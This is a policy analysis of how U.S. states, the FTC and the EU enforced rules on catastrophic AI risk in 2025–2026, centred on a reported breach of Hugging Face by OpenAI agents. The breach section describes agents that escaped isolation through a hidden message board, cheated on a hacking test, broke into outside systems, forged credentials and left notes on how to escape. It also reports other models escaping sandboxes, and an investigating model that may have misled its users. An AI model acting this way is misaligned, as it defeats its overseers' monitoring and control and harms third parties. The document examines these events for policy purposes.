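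Fear of Trump is one possible reason for the slow pace. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported in September that the commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, given the economic and geopolitical drawbacks if other countries did not follow. But four months is ordinary for the Commission, though slow for a danger that changes this quickly. The DSA case against X took two years to produce a fine, and the AI Office was using new powers with a small staff. The FTC, which has decades of experience, did not send its own demands to the two companies until mid-October.

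It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act generally exempts research and testing that a company does before it releases a model, and the agents escaped during tests. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the act therefore does not cover the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk. That argument seems stronger if the company had already released the model it was testing. If the exemption does cover these tests, the act would not apply in one of the situations where a company is most likely to lose control of a model, and only new legislation could fix that.

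Researchers and civil-society organizations want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they asked EU leaders to use every step the act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their models, since the strictest duties now depend on what the companies declare. They argue that these measures would benefit European companies. That may help persuade governments worried about competitiveness, but the Trump administration suspects that the rules are meant to do just that.

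## What has been enforced against catastrophic risk itself?

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, but only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By early December, California had not publicly sought a penalty under that law. Officials from both parties investigated the breach, but mostly under consumer protection laws.

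### The three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The heaviest duties apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. About every three months, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. The law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects safety staff who report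 serious dangers to the authorities.

California's law lets each company decide how much risk to accept instead of setting a safety standard. The state can penalize a company for breaking its own rules or misleading people about them. Analysts for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, which gave legislators a reason to keep this one light.

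Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed a revised version on March 27, 2026. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk instead of the threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries that the legislature first passed. The revision also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

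New York is also setting up an office for frontier AI developers in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office is the closest thing any of the three states has to a specialist AI enforcement unit. It can write rules for these developers (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), but the state's attorney general sues for the penalties (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

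Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, after the House passed it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework*, 2026). It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The three laws are otherwise very similar (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

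| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
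| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, where it fell short, and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

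The auditor checks whether a company complies with the law, which does not require the auditor to test any models. A company could pass with a weak framework as long as it followed that framework.

### The Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training new research models for internal use. The agents were supposed to work separately, and many were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to leave each other messages in an internal software service and to reach the internet through it. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the message board. Engineers rebuilt the service and unintentionally erased the messages. OpenAI restarted its tests of the models' hacking ability, and by July 8 the agents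 had a new message board.

The agents were trying to cheat on one of those tests. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents searched outside services for answers, found exposed Hugging Face credentials on July 10, and broke into Hugging Face's systems over the next two days. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

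Cheng (2026) reports in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* that the breach did no serious damage. But it was not isolated. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by the end of September OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models.

Anthropic had a similar problem. In April, it disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had escaped from an isolated test system and emailed a researcher (Fortune (2026)). This was less alarming because Anthropic had told the model to try to escape, though Mythos also went further than its instructions required. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to such failures.

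This soon changed. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests, and reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. By the fall, an official worried about loss of control therefore had at least four American companies to question.

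### The Republican letter

On August 3, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, and 14 colleagues wrote to Sam Altman about the breach. All 15 were Republicans, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*. In the letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), they said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve 11 categories of records.

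Their questions were about loss of control. They wanted records of earlier break-ins, of staff concerns about testing, and of an agent that had reportedly left notes telling future versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's constraints. They did not mention children, China or political bias. This is good evidence that Republican officials will treat loss of control as a danger in its own right.

The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop its internal tests of advanced hacking until it could run them safely. This remedy fits the harm much better than Florida's later request to halt new models, because the agents escaped during this kind of test. But OpenAI uses the tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a long pause could leave dangerous abilities undiscovered. The letter was not binding on OpenAI.

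Alabama went further later that month and issued a subpoena, Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) cites the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and makes 16 requests, many taken from the coalition's letter. One new request asks for documents showing all damage anyone suffered.

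Another was for the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. Those employees would be excellent witnesses, but staff may be less willing to complain if they expect the government to get their names. The coalition, which included Alabama, had just told OpenAI to make sure that nobody suffered for whistleblowing.

The letter and the subpoena targeted only OpenAI. This was easy to defend in early August, because OpenAI's breach was by far the best known and Anthropic had made its first disclosure only four days before the letter. Focusing on OpenAI alone was harder to defend by October, when at least five of the 15 states joined the group that sued OpenAI and no other developer.

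### California's investigation

California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in early September and served it with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Duball reports that Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Bonta said companies have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing.

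Bonta had a legal basis that most other state attorneys general lacked. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, he approved the change in return for a binding agreement on security, which included an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the agreement, citing Politico. If OpenAI broke it, Bonta may not need to show that any consumer was misled. He also had a personal reason to be strict, since critics could blame him for approving the restructuring.

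| | Republican coalition and Alabama | California |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Consumer-protection and data-privacy law | State law on consumers, privacy and data security, the 2025 agreement, and possibly SB 53 |
| Companies | OpenAI | OpenAI, with Anthropic also under scrutiny |
| Main questions | How the agents escaped, earlier warnings, staff concerns, damage | Model security and the risks models pose |
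| Remedy sought | Preserve records, protect whistleblowers, stop some tests | None announced by early October |

Officials from both parties had much the same worry, but the Republicans asked for the tougher remedy. This is surprising because a 2021 survey by Jacobson and colleagues found that Republican legislators were much less likely than Democrats to want formal regulation of AI. One explanation is that accusing a single company under an old law is easier than supporting new rules for a whole industry. Utah's attorney general signed the letter six months after the White House opposed HB 286, the Utah bill that would have required frontier developers to report safety incidents.

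Bonta was somewhat more even-handed, since he told TheWrap that his office was also looking "very closely" at Anthropic, though that is a much weaker step than a subpoena. His timing deserves the same suspicion as Florida's, because California also elected an attorney general in November.

### The White House accord

On September 4, three state legislators called on AI companies to agree to an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They were Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53; Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act; and Daniel Didech of Illinois. On September 29, Trump secured a pact in which OpenAI and other developers promised stronger internal oversight and independent audits.

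No law makes the companies keep these promises. Semafor, cited by Duball, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played a leading part in shaping them and circulated an early version to the others before the meeting with Trump. The accord fit Trump's earlier policy. In June he had signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, as Latham & Watkins note.

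A voluntary promise can still expose a company to a lawsuit. If a company falsely tells the public that independent auditors check its models, the FTC or a state can sue it for deception. But the promise has to be specific enough for someone to prove it false. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that companies "are going to have to make (the commitments) more specific".

The accord could also weaken the case for enforcement if officials treat it as a substitute. They showed little sign of doing so at first, since the FTC confirmed its investigation the next day and California served its subpoena at about the same time.

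### What SB 53 would allow

New York and Illinois could not have penalized anyone before 2027, so California's law is the only one that could have been enforced by December 2026. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated it with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. No penalty has become public since.

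The Hugging Face breach is a difficult case under SB 53. The law requires companies to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model kills or injures someone;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

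The first three clearly do not cover the breach, because there are no reports of deaths or injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth might apply. The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's report that it "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to find out whether models could exploit flaws in software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The message board also first appeared during training, before the July tests.

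California would still have to show that the agents' conduct counts as deception and that it increased catastrophic risk. The agents forged administrator credentials on July 13, which looks deceptive. The increase in risk is harder to prove, though OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". The state would also need to confirm that the main model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which OpenAI has not said publicly.

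If the breach did qualify, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The deadline was August 4 if OpenAI discovered the breach on July 20, when it connected its agents to Hugging Face, or mid-June if it discovered the breach in late May, when one of its teams noticed the message board. These reports are confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one on time without the public knowing.

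Bonta could also argue that OpenAI broke its own framework. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. If OpenAI promised to monitor its tests and did not, each failure might be a separate violation, whether or not the breach was a reportable incident. This case looks more promising because the state would not have to prove that a catastrophe was close.

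A single $1 million penalty under SB 53 would be less than 0.2 percent of a company's annual revenue, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue can be penalized. Florida's consumer-protection suit could cost OpenAI far more, because a court might count a separate violation for each of thousands of users. SB 53 also has no provision for ordering a company to stop a test or withdraw a model. To get such an order, Bonta would probably have to use California's general unfair competition law, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices.

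So even in the state with the strongest frontier-AI law in force, an attorney general has good reasons to prefer an older law. The preference for consumer-protection cases in Florida, Alabama and elsewhere can be explained without politics.

### Secret evidence and few experts

Investigators depend heavily on the companies for evidence. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the breach, but only what happened from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the message board's first two months and the days in which OpenAI discovered what had happened. A state lawyer can subpoena more evidence, but has to know what to ask for and understand the answer.

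Staff who talk to outsiders risk being fired. According to Duball, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three, by their own account, had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood. A company does need some control over its secrets, and OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information.

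SB 53's whistleblower protections might not have helped them. The law protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues, but not those who report to outside evaluators. This gap is serious because the law encourages companies to use outside evaluators but does not clearly protect an employee who sees the company mislead one and corrects the record.

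Also, very few people can do this work. The METR investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing services that OpenAI provided free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the agents' messages, although a version of that model had taken part in the breach. They could not rule out that it had "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

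An attorney general's office would have the same problem, with less access and probably less expertise. It could hire specialists, but the people who know most about frontier models often work for the companies, used to work for them, or get access from them.

California's legislature tried to address this in August by passing SB 813, under which the state would certify independent organizations to test frontier models by January 2028. Certification would help officials identify competent testers but would not by itself create more of them. Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's audit rules to face the same shortage. Financial auditors often know little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers have rarely done formal audits.

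### Harms that have not happened yet

If no one has been harmed, the state's only evidence may be an unusual log file and an expert's opinion about what a more capable model might do, and the company can find another expert who disagrees.

SB 53 penalizes failures that have already happened, such as a missing document, a late report or a broken promise. These are much easier to prove than the risk of a future disaster, but only loosely related to it. A careful company can violate the law by missing a deadline, even though a company that honestly publishes a reckless plan and then follows it has probably complied.

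Disclosure can still reduce risk indirectly. Customers, investors and legislators can react to what a company reveals, and staff can cite it when managers cut corners. This works less well for the most worrying information, because reports on incidents and internal use are exempt from public-records requests.

### Do fixed duties limit political targeting?

The three laws do make one kind of political enforcement harder, because thresholds for computing power and revenue determine which developers are covered. An official can't decide that OpenAI must publish a framework and xAI need not. The deadlines also reduce arguments about timing, since an attorney general's claim that a developer missed a 72-hour deadline can be checked against the date the company learned of the incident.

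Regular audits would also make selective enforcement easier to detect. From 2028, every large developer covered by Illinois's law will have to publish an auditor's findings each year, so anyone will be able to see if two companies have the same serious failing and the state sues only one. There is no comparable public record for the companies that Alabama, Florida and the FTC did not pursue in 2026, so it is hard to tell whether officials spared them for political reasons or knew less about them.

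But officials keep a lot of discretion. In all three states the attorney general, an elected politician, decides whether to sue for penalties. Their size depends on the "severity" of the violation, and officials could easily disagree about whether a model has shown "materially increased catastrophic risk". New York's new office may reduce this uncertainty by writing rules, but it reports to a superintendent whom the governor appoints.

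Requiring companies to follow their own safety frameworks could even make political targeting easier, because a company that makes many detailed promises has more to break than one that makes a few vague ones. If the Trump administration could enforce such a requirement and wanted to punish Anthropic, it could search the company's long safety documents for a broken commitment and ignore a rival that had committed to almost nothing. Minimum standards that apply to every company would reduce this problem, but legislators would have to agree on what counts as safe enough.

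Companies or officials could also use auditors for their own ends, or target them. Illinois lets a company choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. If the state chose instead, a governor could pick a friendly or hostile one. A safety group that has warned loudly about AI may be well qualified to audit a developer but struggle to persuade a skeptical official that it is neutral. The FTC's demand to METR shows that evaluators can come under investigation.

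The federal government can also make the state laws apply unevenly. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a federal agency could in principle exempt a favored supplier from some of the law's requirements by writing conflicting terms into its contract.

California's Office of Emergency Services is due to begin publishing annual reports on critical safety incidents on January 1, 2027. The first should give some idea of how often companies have used the reporting system. But the law requires the office to combine the figures and remove companies' names, so readers will not be able to tell whether the companies that officials pursued in 2026 had the most incidents.

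## Does political framing draw attention away from catastrophic risk?

By early December 2026, officials had banned DeepSeek from many government devices and had apparently kept minors' data out of the sale of Character.AI. Nobody had yet won a penalty or a court order over AI agents that escaped their developers' control.

Political causes may be part of the reason. Officials have limited time and political will, so the effort they spend on children, bias or China could leave less for catastrophic risk, an effect called crowding out. The opposite effect, spillover, happens when an official starts with a popular cause and then takes on larger dangers.

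### What researchers have counted

The largest relevant count is *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which sorted 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 20, 2026, by which of 24 risks they mention. The documents come from AGORA, Georgetown University's collection of AI laws and policies, and include bills that never passed. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each document omitted a risk, mentioned it briefly or set out detailed measures against it.

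In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) applied the same list of risks to reports from 18 state AI committees, which legislatures and governors set up to study AI and recommend policy. People did the sorting in this study.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Share of those with detailed measures | State committee reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 22% | 16% |
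| Competitive pressure to release unsafe systems | 251 (37%) | 16% | 5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 33% | 11% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 43% | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 43% | 61% |
| Toxic content, including child abuse material | 38 (6%) | 45% | 27% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 26% | 0% |

Federal documents mention weapons and mass harm more often than discrimination, so the dispute over bias evidently did not push those dangers off the federal agenda. Rivalry with other countries may even have helped keep them on it. Of the 684 documents, 415 mention national security, more than any other sector, and people who write about national security naturally think about weapons and cyberattacks. The documents give much less attention to loss of control.

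The state committees had almost the reverse priorities. None of their reports mentions AI pursuing its own goals, while 48 percent of the research papers that Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison do. But most of the reports date from 2023 or 2024, before states began suing over chatbots and children, so those lawsuits can't have drawn the committees' attention away from the risk. The committees also wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks, and 11 of the 18 wanted to help their state's economy. Hope for growth may have distracted them more than any other danger did.

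Both studies contain slips. Migineishvili and colleagues report in their table that 16 percent of the reports mention cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but they give 13 percent in their text, a figure that does not correspond to a whole number of reports. In an appendix, Hung and colleagues swap the descriptions of that category and of fraud. If the labels are wrong rather than the descriptions, the federal count for weapons should be 160.

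The federal count also has larger limits. It gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order, leaves out general laws such as the FTC Act, and has no category for harm to children. Because one document can mention several risks and the researchers treat the six years as a single period, the count can't be used to test for crowding out, which would require checking whether attention to one risk fell as attention to another rose.

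The sorting is also not fully reliable. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the classification, warns that the model tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a document uses governance language. According to the group's *MIT AI Governance Map*, a systematic check was still under way in 2026.

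A policy can also mention a risk without enforcing any rules about it. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on how well they address 29 risks, from 0 for ignoring a risk to 3 for rules with a way to enforce them. The average score was 0.64. The scores are one person's judgments, but they fit the record of enforcement against frontier developers.

### State laws in 2025 and 2026

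Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, of which 14 regulated companion chatbots or something similar. Only California and New York had passed such laws in 2025. Of the 14 states that did so in 2026, Republicans fully controlled eight and Democrats six. The number of new laws on frontier models fell from two in 2025 to one in the first half of 2026, an Illinois law that the governor had not yet signed when Brennen wrote.

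Federal pressure explains this at least as well as crowding out does. The White House opposed state rules on frontier models and proposed to spare child-safety laws, so legislators had a good reason to regulate chatbots instead. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, the administration's other target, also nearly disappeared. The number of states that had passed any AI law by July fell from 39 to 29. If chatbot bills had only taken time away from other AI bills, we would not expect fewer states to legislate.

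The numbers depend on which laws each source includes. Brennen's center at New York University counted 159 state AI laws in 2025, while MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes Connecticut's new law as regulating frontier developers, but Brennen says the state adopted only one narrow part of the frontier laws elsewhere, whistleblower protection. With only one to three frontier laws a year, a disagreement over how to classify one of them can reverse the trend.

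A law's subject can also be a poor guide to its reach. Engine, which represents start-ups and dislikes most of these laws, reports that Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. Courts can order a company to shut down or retrain an offending model. A tally by subject would count this as a chatbot law, but it gives judges a power that even California's SB 53 does not.

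### Sixteen enforcement actions

Sorting enforcement actions raises the same problem. The table below covers 16 prominent actions by American and EU authorities from January 2025 to early December 2026. It leaves out private lawsuits, congressional inquiries, general studies and letters that only warned. An action counts as addressing catastrophic risk if officials complained about AI escaping human control, AI-aided weapons or major cyberattacks by AI. This rule is generous because it includes the break-ins by AI agents, which killed nobody.

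| Action | Stated harm | Enforcer's party | Legal ground | Remedy sought | Result | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, New York and Virginia against DeepSeek | Chinese access to data, censorship | Both | Control of state devices | Ban | Banned | No |
| Italy against DeepSeek | Loss of privacy | None | EU privacy law | Halt to use of Italians' data | App left Italian stores | No |
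| Missouri's letters to four chatbot makers | Political bias | Republican | Consumer protection | Documents | No known lawsuit | No |
| Kentucky against Character.AI | Harm to children | Republican | Consumer protection | Penalties, safer product | No known ruling | No |
| California against xAI over Grok | Sexual images | Democratic | Deepfake, child-abuse and consumer law | End to the images | Open in February | No |
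| European Commission against X over Grok | Sexual images | None | Digital Services Act | Fine, safer product | Open | No |
| Trump administration against Anthropic | Unreliable military supplier | Republican | Procurement law | Exclusion | One designation upheld, one struck down | No |
| Florida against OpenAI | Harm to children, violence, break-ins | Republican | Consumer protection, injury law | Penalties, limits on minors' use and new models | Pending | Depends on coding |
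| 42 states' inquiry into OpenAI | Harm to children, misuse of data | Both | Consumer protection | Documents | Open | No |
| FTC's inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Danger to consumers, including from escaped agents | Republican | FTC Act | Documents, testimony | Open | Yes |
| Homeland Security against DeepSeek | Chinese access to data | Republican | Control of federal software | Ban | Banned | No |
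| 15 states' letter to OpenAI and Alabama's subpoena | Loss of control | Republican | Consumer protection, privacy | Records, pause in hacking tests | None known | Yes |
| EU AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Loss of control | None | AI Act | Information | Replies under review | Yes |
| California's inquiry into OpenAI | Loss of control | Democratic | Consumer protection, 2025 agreement | Documents | Open | Yes |
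| Eight states against OpenAI | Harm to children, deceived adults, break-ins | Seven Republicans, one Democrat | Consumer protection | Penalties, limits on self-improving models | Pending | Depends on coding |
| 42 states in Character.AI's bankruptcy | Exposure of children's data | Both | Bankruptcy law | Protection of chats | Buyer not due to get minors' data | No |

Four of the 16 actions (25 percent) address catastrophic risk if the Florida and eight-state lawsuits count only as child protection. The total rises to six (38 percent) if those two lawsuits also count as catastrophic risk.

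The second coding, which counts the lawsuits under both headings, describes them better. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) reports that the state cites fears of extinction, a danger not specific to children, and quotes its demand for "third-party approved safety guardrails". In the eight-state cases, Idaho's complaint cites "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But this coding overstates the attention to these dangers, because only one of the five counts in Arizona's suit is about escaped agents.

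If each case can have only one label, spillover will look like crowding out. When an attorney general adds loss of control to a child-safety lawsuit, the case counts only as a child-safety case. The effect is larger if the eight lawsuits, which the states filed separately, count as eight cases. Catastrophic risk then appears in 17 percent of cases (4 of 23) with one label per case, or 57 percent (13 of 23) with multiple labels. Someone could therefore choose the coding rule that supports their view of whether enforcement neglects catastrophic risk.

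These percentages can't be generalized to all enforcement, because the cases in the table were chosen for their prominence and mostly for their connection to politics. Agencies also keep many inquiries secret. Brennen mentions that the Trump administration restricted or delayed the release of some frontier models on national-security grounds, and such decisions leave little public record to code. Even if the 16 cases were a random sample, 4 out of 16 would be compatible with a true share of about 7 to 52 percent.

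The order of events is more informative. None of the seven earliest actions in the table addresses catastrophic risk. Of the nine that began in or after June 2026, four address it under the strict coding and six under the other. Officials were still concerned about children and China that summer, but after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, enforcers from both American parties and the EU responded, although the FTC had opened its inquiry for other reasons. A serious incident seems to have mattered more than the other issues competing for attention.

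### Availability cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a theory of how a risk can absorb too much attention. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people talk about a danger, others recall it more easily and talk about it too. Some repeat the claim because they assume that so many others must know something. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid looking callous. The danger can then seem to keep growing without any new evidence.

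Kuran and Sunstein called people who deliberately set off such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". Their best-known example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a buried chemical dump. Residents' fears became national news in 1978, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to residents' health remained weak.

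The campaign over chatbots and children has some of the same features. It focuses on a few named teenagers, though nobody knows how common the harm is, and a legislator who votes against a chatbot bill risks seeming indifferent to the teenagers' deaths. Attorneys general have a strong incentive to publicize the worst cases. But the evidence grew along with the campaign, as courts saw chat logs and OpenAI published an estimate of how many users talk about suicide. True beliefs can spread this way too, so rapid growth in concern doesn't show that the concern is exaggerated.

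The theory also helps explain why officials neglected loss of control for so long. Before 2026, they could picture it only from films and laboratory tests. The Hugging Face breach supplied a real example, and within three months Idaho was writing about the collapse of civilization, a big step from a breach that did no serious damage. People who worry about catastrophic risk can also benefit from a cascade, and they should probably be as suspicious of one that helps their cause as of any other.

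### Does one worry push out another?

People used to complain mostly that talk of AI catastrophe distracted from present harms. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Both its argument and the argument that child safety distracts from catastrophe depend on people having a limited amount of concern.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risk from AI, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

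This is good evidence against the complaint in *Nature*, but only indirect evidence about the reverse effect. Concern about present harms was much higher to begin with, and a dominant worry may be harder to displace than a weak one. Reading a few headlines is also very different from following two years of news about teenagers' deaths.

Studies of other risks have had similar results over a longer period. Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear displaces an old one. The COVID-19 pandemic was a strong test of this idea. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and reported in 2021 that concern about climate change had hardly fallen. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) also found no sign that worry about the pandemic reduced worry about the climate, though people posted less about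 climate change on Twitter when they posted more about the pandemic.

Voters can worry about chatbots and rogue agents at the same time, but an attorney general's technology lawyers have limited hours, and work on one issue leaves less time for the other. Crowding out is therefore more likely inside government offices than in public opinion, though no one seems to have measured it there. Forty-two states joined the inquiry into OpenAI's treatment of minors and data, while only 15 signed the letter about the break-ins. Some offices that didn't sign may have been too busy with the inquiry, but they may also have disliked a letter that only Republicans signed, or preferred to wait for California.

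### Is attention to present harms a distortion?

The best argument that nothing has gone wrong is that attention is going to harms for which there is evidence, many of which are already happening. Children have died, and an attacker has used a DeepSeek model to break into banks. Courts exist mainly to deal with injuries that have already occurred, to people who can testify about them. On this view, a prosecutor who set aside such cases to pursue a disaster that may never happen would fail the people he works for.

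There is also no agreed standard for how much attention each risk should get. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports on a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes if current trends continue. If they are right, the line between ordinary and catastrophic risks is much less clear than participants in the dispute assume. Hung and colleagues used the same survey and found that the largest gap between experts' concern and federal coverage was in finance, which rarely comes up in political disputes over AI.

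The reply is that a harm does not necessarily deserve more attention because it is already happening. Suppose a danger has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 100,000 people. It would kill 1,000 people a year on average, although in most years nobody would die and no one could sue. The weakness of this reply is that nobody can currently say whether the true figure is closer to 1 percent or 0.01 percent. At 0.01 percent, the average would be 10 deaths a year, and a chatbot that encourages suicide might well be the more urgent problem.

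It is easier to judge whether officials chose sensible targets and remedies for the harm they named. Missouri's letters about antisemitism left out xAI, and Washington's ban on DeepSeek left out a Chinese developer with a better hacking model. Both choices were questionable regardless of how much attention bias or China deserves. There is considerably stronger evidence that political causes distort how officials act on a risk than that these causes reduce total attention to catastrophic risk.

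### What would have happened without these causes?

Officials paid attention to loss of control without tying it to child protection. The 15 Republican attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach did not mention children, and California and the EU also acted on the breach directly.

Child protection probably made more difference to the lawsuits. Florida already had a judge, a legal theory and lawyers who knew the company from its June case, so it could respond to the break-ins with a motion. No state is known to have sued over the break-ins alone, and the eight that sued in October also made claims about children. Without those claims, they might have sued later or stopped at letters and subpoenas.

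Concern about child protection may also have saved the state laws on catastrophic risk. When Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned the deal on a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, she said it could let technology companies continue to exploit children, artists and conservatives. The moratorium then failed, and California enacted SB 53 less than three months later. Several other Republicans opposed the moratorium, so it might have failed anyway. Still, even though it did not require the senator to care about frontier models, this is the best example of spillover in the record.

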